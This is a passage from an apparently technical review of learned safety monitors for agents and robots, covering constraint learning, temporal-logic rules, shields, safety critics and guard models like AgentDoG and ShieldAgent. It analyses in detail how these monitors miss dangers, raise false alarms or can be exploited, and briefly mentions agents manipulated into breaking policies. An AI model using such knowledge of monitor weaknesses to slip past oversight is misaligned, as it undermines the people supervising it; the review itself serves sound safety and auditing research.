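A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Baert and colleagues wrongly state that their tree defines a convex safe region because boxes are convex and a union of convex sets is convex. A union of convex sets need not be convex, as their own example shows. The point (0.1, 0.3) is in the first box and (0.7, 0.9) is in the second, but their midpoint, (0.4, 0.6), is in neither, and the one clause that survives pruning marks it as dangerous.

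They wanted convexity because they build on an earlier result, which shows that an agent's policy is safe if the average features of its behaviour lie inside a suitable convex set. Boxes around individual states do not meet the conditions of that result, so its guarantee does not apply to them.

The experiments do not depend on the guarantee, since the agent receives a penalty in every state outside the boxes, whatever shape the boxes form together. A convex region would have made the example worse, because the smallest one that contains both boxes also contains the whole straight line from start to goal, including the part the experts avoided.

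### Moving a constraint to another task

Baert and colleagues also tested whether an agent can use constraints learned from a different task or robot. They used a simple robot called Point and a more complex one called Car, which has two separately driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a location without entering hazards, and in the Push task, it had to push a box there. The table gives the results for Point, averaged over ten runs. Cost measures violations of the true constraint, so lower is safer.

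| Source of the constraint | Reward on Goal | Cost on Goal | Reward on Push | Cost on Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9 | 27.9 | 0.6 | 54.5 |
| Point, Push | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Car, Goal | 12.2 | 41.0 | 0.9 | 50.3 |
| Car, Push | 0.1 | 13.9 | 0.5 | 25.7 |

When the Point robot used the Goal constraint on the Push task, its cost was 54.5, about twice the 26.2 it had with the Push constraint. When it used the Push constraint on the Goal task, its cost fell to 4.5, but mainly because it hardly did the task, and its reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5.

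Both tasks require the robot to avoid hazards, so a rule that described the hazards should have worked in both. Each formula probably describes the range of states that the experts happened to visit on one task. Qadri and colleagues showed that a learned constraint depends on how the demonstrator can move, but that does not explain this failure, because the robot was the same. The Push demonstrations also came from agents that were not doing the task well, since Baert and colleagues report that current methods struggle with Push even when given the true constraint.

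Transfer between robots on the same task worked better, but not reliably. With Car's Goal constraint, Point kept 88 per cent of its reward, but its cost rose by 47 per cent. With Point's Goal constraint, Car's reward was only 4.9, compared with 15.1 under its own constraint.

An earlier paper, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), had more success with a constraint learned from a simulated walking robot called Ant. It transferred the constraint to a Point robot with a different reward and to an Ant with two disabled legs, and both reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two simpler methods forbade so much that the new agents earned less reward than an agent trained without any constraint. Overly broad constraints can therefore be a problem whether or not people can read them.

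### Reading the learned rules

One advantage of a readable formula is that an auditor can spot such problems before anyone transfers it. Baert and colleagues also learned rules from recordings of drivers on German motorways. In simulations, agents trained with these rules left the road less often and had fewer collisions than agents trained without constraints, or with a hand-designed penalty for both. But some of the rules look wrong:

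- The rules set a minimum speed of 20.67 metres per second, or about 74 km/h. A monitor with this rule would flag every car in a traffic jam.
- They require a gap of at least 18.83 metres to the car ahead at any speed. At the maximum permitted speed of about 171 km/h, a car covers that distance in 0.4 seconds. The tree compares one feature at a time with a constant, so it cannot relate the gap to the speed unless someone supplies a feature such as stopping distance.
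- They require the same gap to the car behind, so a driver can break the rule because somebody else is tailgating.
- One rule flags a car in the right-hand lane when the lane to its left is clear for a long way in both directions. Baert and colleagues call this rule debatable, because it pushes the agent out of the right-hand lane. German drivers must generally keep right.

Someone who knows driving can find these problems without running the monitor. To find them in a neural network, a tester would have to think of trying a traffic jam or an empty left-hand lane.

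Printed rules can also mislead. In the Goal task, each sensor reading lies between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning that the robot is in a hazard. One printed clause marks a state as dangerous if a certain reading is above 1.0, which seems impossible. The clause survived pruning, so it must have been true sometimes during training. The actual threshold was probably slightly below 1 and was rounded up when printed. An auditor working from the printed formula might delete a useful clause.

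### Constraints on the order of events

The boxes apply to one moment at a time, but some behaviour is acceptable only in a certain order. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses normal traces of language-model agents' tool calls to learn which tools should follow which, and summarises the conditions under which a sequence makes sense. In a clinic, for example, the agent should analyse a patient's symptoms before choosing a department, and should not send someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

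*TraceAegis* introduces a dataset of 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours in each of two settings, healthcare and company purchasing, and reports F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. Each abnormal case breaks either the expected order or the expected meaning, so the scores measure how well the system recognises unusual behaviour, whether or not it is harmful. The system would also flag a harmless new order of calls. Unlike the inverse methods, it has no reward to help it distinguish a sequence the agent avoided from one the agent never needed.

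*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns constraints as temporal logic formulas by alternating between two steps. First, a genetic algorithm creates formulas by combining and mutating earlier ones. A formula scores highly if it rejects many runs by previously trained agents, but scores zero if it rejects even one expert run. Larger formulas lose points. The second step trains a new agent to maximise reward while obeying the best formula, then adds its runs to those that the next formula should reject.

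Suppose a robot should always avoid red areas and avoid blue ones until it has reached green. If the first formula forbids only red, the next agent may take a shortcut through blue. The genetic algorithm then has to find a formula that rejects the shortcut but still accepts every expert run. Because of this requirement, a single careless demonstration can rule out the correct formula.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. For one learned formula per task, they also generated 1,000 runs that obeyed it and counted how many violated the true constraint:

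| Task | True constraint | Expert runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First navigation task | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% |
| Second navigation task | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% |
| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg in contact with the hole after tilting it, and with the gripper until it is in | 100 | 11.2% |

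They compared ILCL with five other methods. Three of these learn numerical constraints on single states and actions, and the other two learn rewards for imitating the expert's behaviour in stages. In new environments, all five violated the true constraint in more than 85.9 per cent of runs, with one exception. This was an imitation method on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task, but the rate was still 63.3 per cent for inserting a peg into holes at new angles.

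Cho and colleagues attribute this high rate partly to their strict measure, which counts a run as a violation if the agent breaks the constraint at any step. They also blame their training method, which lets an agent accept some violations in return for reward. The 11.2 per cent in the table supports this second explanation, because it covers only runs that obeyed the learned formula. Most of the failures therefore probably came from agents disobeying the formula, which a shield could have prevented. Cho and colleagues also made the task easier for all the methods by supplying a vocabulary with every feature that the true constraints needed.

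The learned formulas look similar to the true ones, but small differences in structure can matter. For the first navigation task, with each colour standing for the distance to the nearest area of that colour, they are:

```
true:     G(red > 0.2) and (blue > 0.25 until green < 0.08)
learned:  (G(red > 0.205) and blue > 0.267) until green < 0.081
```

The thresholds are close, but "A until B" is satisfied immediately if B is true at the first step, whatever happens to A. An auditor who compared only the thresholds would miss that a robot starting in a green area satisfies the learned formula even if it then drives through red.

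For the second task, the learned formula has the form "(eventually blue, until green) until red". This nearly always forces the robot to visit red, then green, then blue, but few people would see that at a glance. The formula has a similar gap, because a robot that starts at red satisfies it without visiting the other two colours.

### Making bad examples from good ones

*EvoPlan* makes artificial violations by altering recordings of acceptable behaviour, rather than training agents to find tempting ones. Ten procedures create traces with problems such as speeding, tailgating, running a red light or crowding the people in front, and a language model adds one more variation per recording. Each procedure specifies which direction is worse, such as a smaller gap, but the search has to find the threshold.

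An evolutionary search then proposes STL formulas and scores them by robustness, which is the margin by which a trace satisfies a formula. If the rule requires a gap of five metres and the smallest gap is seven, the robustness is 2. If the smallest gap is four, it is −1. The search maximises:

average robustness on real traces − λ₁ × average positive robustness on altered traces − λ₂ × complexity

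where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. A good formula therefore accepts the real traces, rejects the altered ones and stays short. Although the language includes time intervals, the search rarely used them, and the result for pedestrian areas is simply a list of conditions that must hold at every step.

*EvoPlan* relies on artificial bad examples, as does the main method of Zhang and colleagues. Unlike that method, it does not require a known reward, but people have to think of the kinds of bad behaviour to imitate. Without any of the alterations concerning crowd density, the formula kept only 4 per cent of the detection they had added. Without those concerning clearance, it kept 53 per cent, because the real traces already contained much of the necessary information.

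The developers mined one formula from driving logs and used it to shield a driver based on a vision-language model in Bench2Drive, a driving simulation. The driver had not learned from those logs.

| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 14 | 4 |
| Red-light infractions | 13 | 3 |
| Total infractions | 20 | 7 |
| Completed routes | 32 | 30 |
| Driving score | 62.96 | 65.61 |

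(The first column's total is less than the sum of its collisions and red-light infractions, so it must count some of them together.)

If the shield made no difference and collisions were independent, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3 per cent of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The loss of two completed routes is small by comparison. Five other versions, which gave some weight to the driver's own preference, had between 4 and 9 collisions, with no clear trend as the weight increased.

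### How much the artificial examples help

The developers mined a second formula, for robots moving among pedestrians, from recordings of people steering robots by remote control. They tested it on 1,696 simulated contacts with people and 2,599 periods without contact. Specificity is the share of contact-free periods that the formula does not flag. The second column of the table gives the detection rate for the type of altered trace that the formula detected least often.

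| Method | Weakest type of altered trace | Recall on contacts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvoPlan* | 0.457 | 0.518 | 0.777 |
| Same search without altered traces | 0.000 | 0.477 | 0.790 |
| TeLEx, an earlier method that uses only good examples | 0.026 | 0.499 | 0.788 |

The altered traces make a large difference in the second column, but that column measures the detection of altered traces. Their benefit is much smaller on contacts, where *EvoPlan* caught about 70 more than the same search without altered traces and raised about 34 more false alarms. It also rejected 21.7 per cent of the human demonstrations it learned from, compared with 1.7 per cent without the altered traces, although the method assumes they are all acceptable.

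This formula would not be very useful as a simple alarm, because it missed almost half of the contacts and flagged 22 per cent of the periods without contact. If one period in 100 ended in contact, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The formula did much better as part of a shield. In 1,839 simulated episodes, the share that ended in a collision fell from 38.1 to 18.5 per cent for one navigation agent, and from 30.1 to 5.2 per cent for another. Neither agent's success rate changed significantly. The shield predicts five steps ahead and intervenes only when something is likely to come within a metre, which removes many of the false alarms. It gets people's exact positions from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to estimate them.

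According to the paper, the clause that usually decided the shield's verdict requires at least half a metre between the robot and any pedestrian in front of it. An engineer could have quickly written that clause by hand, but the experiments do not include a shield with only such a rule. They therefore show that enforcing a minimum distance works, but not that mining the distance from data was necessary.

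### Telling habit from safety

The pedestrian formula has 17 clauses, two of which set a minimum clearance in all directions:

```
G(min_clearance >= 0.483)
G(crowd_count >= 3 or min_clearance >= 0.6)
```

Together, they require a clearance of 0.6 metres when fewer than three people are nearby, but only 0.483 metres when there are three or more:

| People nearby | Clearance | Verdict of the two clauses |
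|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 m | flag |
| 4 | 0.55 m | allow |
| 4 | 0.45 m | flag |

This seems backwards as a safety rule, because it lets the robot pass closer when there are more people to hit, but it makes sense as a description of the operators' habits. People steering a robot keep their distance when they have room and squeeze through when they don't. The recordings show that the operators accepted smaller gaps in crowds, but not that those gaps were safe or that 0.55 metres is dangerous next to one person.

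One of the ten alteration procedures, called "density mismatch", produced bad examples that the simple 0.483-metre limit missed, and the search added the crowd clause to catch them. The idea that clearance should depend on crowd density therefore came partly from whoever designed that procedure, not only from the recordings. The threshold of three people came from fitting, since the procedure used six.

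An auditor could test the clause by comparing how often contact follows a 0.55-metre gap in crowds and beside one person, at similar speeds. If contact is at least as common in crowds, the exception only accommodates a lack of space and has no safety justification. The auditor should also check whether a robot can exploit the clause. A robot 0.55 metres from one pedestrian could satisfy it by moving to where it detects two more people, without moving any further from the first.

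If the clause turns out to be a habit, she could relax it instead of deleting it. The shield would always enforce the 0.483-metre limit, and 0.6 metres would become a preference that the robot may give up when there is no room. *EvoPlan* describes the pedestrian formula as preferences, in contrast to the driving rules, but its shield enforces both in the same way. *EvoPlan* also requires a human reviewer to find a formula interpretable before it is accepted, and the crowd clause easily passes that test.

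The 0.483-metre limit needs checking too. The formula allows speeds of up to 2.6 metres per second, at which the robot would cover that distance in less than 0.2 seconds. Another clause allows it to come within 0.452 seconds of a collision. These numbers probably reflect how close the operators came to people, so the auditor would have to compare them with the robot's braking distance. She should also ask about the half-metre clause that usually determines the shield's verdict. The paper says its thresholds were fitted to data, but four of them are exactly 0.500, which is suspicious.

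## Opaque classifiers and mixed designs on the same task

An engineer could question the half-metre clause in the pedestrian formula because she could read it. A neural network has no such clauses, but it can be trained without anyone choosing predicates in advance. Opaque monitors for agents include safety critics and guard models, which are language models trained to judge an agent's traces.

### Predicting failure with a safety critic

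A safety critic takes in a state *s* and a proposed action *a*, and estimates the probability *q*(*s*, *a*) that the run will end in failure. It learns from recorded steps. If a step ended in failure, the target for the estimate is 1. Otherwise, the target is the critic's own current estimate for the next state *s′* and the agent's next action *a′*. Training moves the estimate towards the target. Because the same action can have several outcomes, the estimate settles on their average:

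*q*(*s*, *a*) = P(failure now) + P(no failure now) × average of *q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Suppose a robot crosses a dry stretch of ramp, where it has a 5 per cent chance of falling, and then a wet stretch, where the chance is 20 per cent. After that it is on safe ground. The critic's estimates start at zero.

| | Estimate on the dry stretch | Estimate on the wet stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After one update | 0.05 | 0.20 |
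| After two updates | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24 | 0.20 |

The second update gives the right answer, since 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 is also 0.24.

Safety critics use nearly the same arithmetic as the icy ledge example, but they don't use a model of the environment, as He, León and Belardinelli (2021) point out in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* A critic also stores its estimates in a network instead of a table, so it returns a number even for states that nobody has recorded. That number may be a sensible generalisation or a bad guess.

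A critic's estimate can differ from the true probability of failure. The critic above assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recordings, so its estimates go out of date when the agent changes. Many implementations also multiply the next estimate by a discount slightly below 1 to keep training stable. With a discount of 0.99, a failure certain to happen in 100 steps gets an estimate of only about 0.37.

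### Predicting the margin to failure

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, predict a margin instead of a probability. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle, for example, or the money left in a budget, and it is negative once the agent has failed. Without the discount, their update is

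*Q*(*z*, *a*) = min(margin after the action, highest *Q*(*z′*, *a′*) over all next actions *a′*)

where *z* is the network's internal summary of the text it has received. *Q* is therefore the smallest margin the agent will face if it does its best from then on.

One of their shopping examples shows why looking ahead matters. An agent has a budget of $50 and a cart worth $469.89, and can remove at most five of the seven items before checkout. The agent, an unguarded language model, first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. That left two removals and four items, priced at $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99. By then, even removing the two most expensive would have left a total of $50.99, which is $0.99 over budget. A monitor that checked only the next step would have registered a lower total each time. The agent paid $118.98.

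Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard, a language model with a billion parameters, to predict these margins and take over when necessary. In a driving simulation described to it in words, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs. A guardrail that received the car's exact position did so in 85.2 per cent, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, did so in 39.5 per cent. In the shopping task, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o.

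ReGuard recognised only 56 per cent of the actions that led to failure when Pandya and colleagues compared its verdicts on proposed actions with what happened next. They explain that it overestimates its ability to recover. Its reported F1 of 0.99, however, measures agreement with the better-informed guardrail on whether a safe action still exists.

### Guard models for agent traces

A guard model receives the text of a trace and returns a verdict. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a family of guard models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A trace counts as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, as in AutoSpec. A second set of models diagnoses unsafe traces by choosing one of 8 sources of risk, one of 14 ways of failing and one of 10 kinds of harm.

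The training data are synthetic. For each trace, software picks one category from each of the three lists and some tools from a set of about 10,000. A language model plans a task in which that risk arises, and other models write the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. In the safe version, the agent notices the problem and deals with it. The process produced over 100,000 traces, and automatic checks rejected about 48 per cent.

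The test set, ATBench, came from the same process but used different tools. Its first version had 500 traces, half of them unsafe. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) introduced newer models and tested them on a version with 1,000 traces, 497 of them unsafe. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Traces in test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of safe traces flagged |
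|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 500 | 92.8% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 500 | 90.0% | 84.7% | 97.6% | 18% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 1,000 | 64.0% | 59.2% | 88.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,000 | 69.0% | 65.6% | 79.3% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 73.7% | 68.5% | 87.1% | 40% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 1,000 | 72.4% | 69.2% | 80.3% | 35% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, unified version | 1,000 | 78.4% | 79.8% | 75.7% | 19% |

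The original AgentDoG model wrongly flagged one safe trace in ten on the first version of the test and six in ten on the second. Its score of 92.8 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on traces from real agents, which probably differ from its training data more than the second test did. GPT-5.2's first score is also doubtful, because GPT-5.2 was one of the four models whose votes determined the labels. People reviewed every trace on which the four disagreed, but only a fifth of the others.

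AgentDoG 1.5 learned from only about 1,000 traces. GPT-5.4 wrote a line of reasoning for each, and the developers kept the examples that would do most to help the model recognise risks. The unified version, which learned to judge and diagnose together, was the most accurate model in the test but missed about 121 of the 497 unsafe traces. If one trace in 100 were unsafe, only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

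The diagnoses are much less reliable than the verdicts. On the first test, AgentDoG identified the source of the risk in 82.0 per cent of unsafe traces, but how the agent failed in only 32.4 per cent. The unified version of *AgentDoG 1.5* identified the failure correctly in 9.5 per cent. Its developers had not tuned it for diagnosis, and the categories overlap enough to make the task hard. Still, an auditor should not assume that the diagnosis is correct because the verdict is.

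### Constraints stored in a network

Networks can also store constraints inferred from acceptable behaviour. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) starts with expert demonstrations, a model of how the system moves and a controller that heads for the goal without regard for safety. One network is trained to separate the states the experts visited from those the controller visits. New simulated states are then labelled safe or unsafe by comparing the network's score with a threshold. A second network is trained on these labels, and a filter uses it to replace each unsafe control with the nearest safe one.

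To measure the cost of inferring the labels, Yang and Sibai trained the same kind of filter on the true labels:

| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, inferred labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding a circle | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car with limited steering | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
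| Quadrotor drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Inference reduced performance slightly on the first three tasks but substantially on the drone task. A slower training method reduced the drone's collisions to 9.3 per cent, so a shortcut in training caused part of the gap.

For the simple robot, a plot of the constraint shows that the network correctly classified the circle as forbidden. As Yang and Sibai expected, it also classified distant areas that the experts had never visited as forbidden. An engineer can notice this on a two-dimensional plot, but the drone's state has six variables, too many to show on one such plot. The results also depend heavily on the threshold, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the tasks. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing it by performance on validation data. If that means counting collisions, someone must already be able to recognise the failures that the method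 is supposed to infer.

### What a network can use and what it hides

The first argument for opaque monitors is that they can work directly from text. ReGuard takes the text of a shopping page as input, and AgentDoG takes a whole conversation, including tool calls. In one of AgentDoG's examples, a user asks an agent to send money to Zhang Wei. The search returns three contacts with that name, and the agent picks the colleague without asking which one the user meant. A rule could catch this only if someone had defined a predicate such as "recipient is ambiguous". A guard model can detect the problem from the text, and can also combine many weak cues that nobody has named.

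People's ideas about danger still shape a guard model through its training data. *AgentDoG* generated its examples from three lists of categories, so the data may omit dangers outside those lists. The network may recognise them anyway, but that would have to be tested on traces from another source.

Errors are hard to locate in a network. *AgentDoG* includes a method that measures how much each step in a trace raised the probability of the agent's final action. In the money example, it identifies the step where the agent assumed the user meant the colleague. This helps an investigator find the relevant part of a long trace. But the method explains the agent's action, not the guard's verdict, and the evidence for it is a few case studies.

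Repairs are a bigger problem because a network uses the same weights for many verdicts. A simple scorer might add 0.7 if a command deletes files, 0.5 if it runs at night and 0.4 if there is no backup, and flag any total above 1. It would wrongly flag a routine nightly clean-up, which scores 1.2. Training on this example lowers the two weights involved, say by 0.15 each, and the clean-up now scores 0.9. But a daytime deletion without a backup, which the scorer used to flag at 1.1, now scores 0.95 and gets through. Adding an exception for nightly clean-ups to a rule would have changed the verdict only for those clean-ups.

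Real guard models show similar shifts between versions. On the larger ATBench, the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG 1.5 was 8.4 percentage points more accurate than its predecessor, but it missed about 98 unsafe traces, compared with 55 for the older model. The two versions differ in both their underlying language model and their training data, so the update was not a single repair.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

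None of the agent experiments discussed so far tests the common assumption that a readable monitor must be less accurate. That would require training a rule learner and a neural network on the same labelled traces and testing both on the same new ones. The language-model classifier in AutoSpec's tests had only ten labelled examples, and neither AgentDoG paper includes a learned rule set. The closest comparisons each gave one of the two methods extra information.

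*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a system called NeuPro with an ordinary neural classifier on photographs of a real robot. NeuPro uses a network to determine which predicates hold, then applies readable rules to those predicates. The classifier labels each photograph "safe" or "unsafe" directly.

| Task | Neural classifier | NeuPro |
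|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Cabinet | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Above | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Collision | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Close | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pointing | 0.86 | 0.92 |

NeuPro was at least as accurate as the classifier on every task, so readability did not reduce accuracy here. But experts gave NeuPro the rules, while the classifier had to learn them from examples. The dataset also pairs each photograph with safety labels for those same rules, so a missing predicate could not lower NeuPro's accuracy. The result shows that correct rules help a network learn, but not that rules learned from traces would do as well.

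*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) tested a system that checks web agents against written policies. GPT-4o was given the same policies and asked for a verdict directly. ShieldAgent was right in about 91 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in about 75 per cent. ShieldAgent also identified 90 per cent of the broken rules, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-4o. However, ShieldAgent had specialised tools and two models trained for the job, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The unsafe traces came from agents manipulated into breaking at least one of the extracted policies, so the test contained few dangers that the policies did not cover.

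The reported advantage over earlier guardrails also needs correcting. Chen and colleagues give it as 11.3 per cent, which is the relative gain over a method that asks GPT-4o about each rule in turn. Another method in their results, GuardAgent, did better than that one, with an average accuracy of 83.1 per cent. ShieldAgent's lead over GuardAgent is about 8 percentage points. (The "ShieldAgent" in the AgentDoG results is a different model with the same name, so those results do not compare the two approaches.)

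He et al. compared a neural shield with an exact one. The neural shield learns a model of the environment, simulates 10 or 20 possible futures for each action, and replaces the action if too many of them look unsafe. The exact shield looks ahead using the simulator itself. In randomly generated grids, agents averaged 33.7 violations per test episode without a shield, 4.5 with the neural shield and none with the exact one. But agents with the neural shield earned about four times as much reward as those with the exact shield. In the most random driving task, agents had slightly fewer violations per episode with the neural shield (0.18) than with the exact one (0.22). The exact shield had access to the simulator's program, so the experiment shows the value of a correct model more than any effect of readability.

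A better experiment would also separate the performance lost by replacing raw traces with predicates from the performance lost by restricting the learner to short rules. This could be done by training one network on raw traces and another on the predicate values alone, then comparing both with the learned rules. If the first network had an F1 of 0.90, the second 0.84 and the rules 0.83, nearly all of the loss would come from the predicates, and the remedy would be better predicates rather than longer rules.

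### Logic with uncertain predicates

NeuPro is one of several mixed designs, in which a network estimates whether each predicate holds and logic combines the answers. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, apply the idea to an agent that learns by trial and error. In their example, a network looking through a car's camera gives an 80 per cent chance that there is an obstacle ahead. A hand-written rule says that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9:

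`0.9 :: crash :- obstacle_ahead, accelerate`

If the car accelerates, the chance of a crash is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the chance of staying safe is 0.28.

Instead of blocking the action, the shield makes it less likely. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the chance that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent would accelerate with probability 0.5 and all its other actions are safe. The new probability of accelerating is

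(0.5 × 0.28) / (0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.22

The agent's overall chance of staying safe on this step rises from 0.64 to 0.84. Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never makes an agent less safe according to its safety model. But the car still accelerates about one time in five, even though the model gives a 72 per cent chance that this will cause a crash. An engineer who needs a strict limit would have to add a threshold.

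A shield of this kind also lets the agent learn from the risk, because training adds a penalty of −log P(safe), which is small when the chosen behaviour is likely to be safe. The same penalty can be used to train the network that detects obstacles, but training could then reduce the penalty by making the network detect fewer obstacles. To prevent this, the detector needs its own labels or has to stay fixed.

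NeuPro uses this ability to pass corrections through logic to train the predicates themselves. One of its rules amounts to:

`dangerous if holding(robot, X) and sharp(X) and close_to_person(X)`

Suppose the robot has scissors in its gripper. The network gives 0.95 for "holding" and 0.80 for "close to person", and a list of background facts includes the fact that scissors are sharp. NeuPro multiplies the two values to get 0.76. Training raises this product if the photograph is labeled "dangerous" and lowers it if the label is "safe". In both cases, the less certain predicate changes more, whether or not it was the wrong one. The advantage is that people don't have to label every predicate in every photograph.

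Ye and colleagues tested scenes in which holding a hard object above a laptop was dangerous but holding a soft one was not. NeuPro classified all of them correctly, while Qwen3.5, a general vision-language model, misclassified every hard-object scene when it had not been given the rule. NeuPro's background facts make some errors easy to fix. If it failed on a new kind of mug, an engineer could add "hard" to the mug's entry, but editing the facts would not help if the object detector had missed the mug.

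Multiplying the values assumes that the predicates are independent. If "holding" has a probability of 0.6 and "close" 0.5, the product is 0.30, but the true probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50, depending on how they are related. The systems also compute "or" differently. For two independent reasons for danger, each with probability 0.5, Yang and colleagues' method gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. NeuPro roughly takes the larger value, so its answer can stay close to 0.5. With an alarm threshold of 0.6, the same readable rule would raise an alarm in one system and not in the other.

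### Rules from policy documents

ShieldAgent gets its rules from regulations and company policies. GPT-4o extracts individual requirements and translates them into temporal logic, then revises vague rules and merges overlapping ones. People may review the result. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action and uses language models and other tools to decide whether each predicate is true. Software then checks the rules.

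ShieldAgent gives each rule a weight learned from examples labelled safe or unsafe, so a broken rule does not automatically block an action. It compares taking the action with not taking it, and assigns each option a probability proportional to *e* raised to the total weight of the rules that option satisfies. It allows the action if the probability advantage of taking it over not taking it reaches a threshold.

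Suppose one rule, with a weight of 2, forbids deleting records without the owner's consent. The owner has not consented, so deleting satisfies no rule and not deleting satisfies this one. If these are the only two options, their probabilities are 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 and 0.88, and with a threshold of zero ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. Now add a rule with a weight of 3 that requires the agent to delete records after a certain date, which has passed. Deleting now has a probability of e³/(e³ + e²) ≈ 0.73, and ShieldAgent allows it even though it breaks the consent rule. An auditor who reads the rules without their weights could therefore predict the wrong verdict.

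Unlike the shields of Yang and colleagues, ShieldAgent treats every predicate as simply true or false. If a model is only 55 per cent sure that the owner consented, ShieldAgent discards that uncertainty before applying the rules. Its checks average more than 30 seconds per case, compared with about 6 for asking GPT-4o directly. When Chen and colleagues used ShieldAgent to give a web agent feedback as it worked, the share of successful GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent, though nearly half still broke a policy.

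The mixed designs differ in what they learn:

| System | Source of the rules | What the system learns | Predicate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic shield | People write them | The agent's behaviour | Probabilities from a network |
| NeuPro | Experts write them | The predicates | Probabilities from a network |
| ShieldAgent | A language model extracts them from policies | The weights of the rules | True or false, from models and tools |

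None of them learns new rules from examples, as World2Rules and the method of Parac and colleagues do.

### What an audit of the rules can miss

In all these designs, the meaning of a predicate depends on the network or tool that evaluates it. Suppose the car's detector performs badly in fog and gives a 10 per cent chance of an obstacle when one is directly ahead. The crash rule has not changed, but its effect has:

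| Detector's estimate for the obstacle | Calculated chance that accelerating is safe | Chance of accelerating after shielding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

In fog, the shield hardly reduces the original 50 per cent chance of accelerating. The rule is correct, so an auditor who reads only the rule would approve it in both cases.

Detector errors also compound across conditions. If a rule has two conditions and each detector recognises its condition 90 per cent of the time, the rule catches only about 81 per cent of the dangers it describes, assuming independent errors. With three conditions, it catches about 73 per cent.

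A predicate trained through a rule can come to mean something other than its name. Suppose every dangerous training photograph shows the robot holding scissors near a person at one particular desk, and no safe photograph shows that desk. The network could learn to output "close to person" whenever the desk is visible. The rule would classify every training photograph correctly and look sensible to a reader, but it and every other rule using the predicate would fail when someone approached the robot in another room.

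Auditors therefore have to test the predicates separately. Ye and colleagues tested eight and found NeuPro more accurate than two vision-language models on all of them, but they used only five test images for each predicate. Even a perfect score on five images would be compatible with an error rate of about 45 per cent. They also tested predicates with different objects and in different tasks, which is a better way to expose a shortcut like the desk, and NeuPro stayed accurate.

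When a mixed monitor gives a wrong verdict, an engineer can replace the network's predicate values with values she has checked by hand and run the rules again. If this corrects the verdict, she needs to fix a predicate detector; if not, the fault is in the rules or the vocabulary. NeuPro uses one network for all its predicates, so retraining it to recognise "close to person" could change its outputs for "holding". But she would still know which predicate to collect new examples for, whereas a guard model that maps a trace directly to a verdict has no predicate values for her to replace.

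## Experiments with people who read the rules

An engineer who can read a monitor's rules still has to notice when one of them is wrong. Some researchers ask people how clear a rule seems, and others give them a task with right and wrong answers. People rate learned rules as very clear, but results on the tasks are mixed.

### Ratings of clarity

Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners to compare AutoSpec's rules with the language-model classifier from their other tests. Each practitioner had more than a year's experience developing or deploying machine-learning systems. They saw a trace, its correct label and each method's explanation of its verdict for each of four scenarios, two with code and two with household robots. They then rated both methods for each scenario from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

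| What they rated | AutoSpec's rules | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding a decision | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Ease of modifying the method to improve it | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deploying it | 4.80 | 2.77 |

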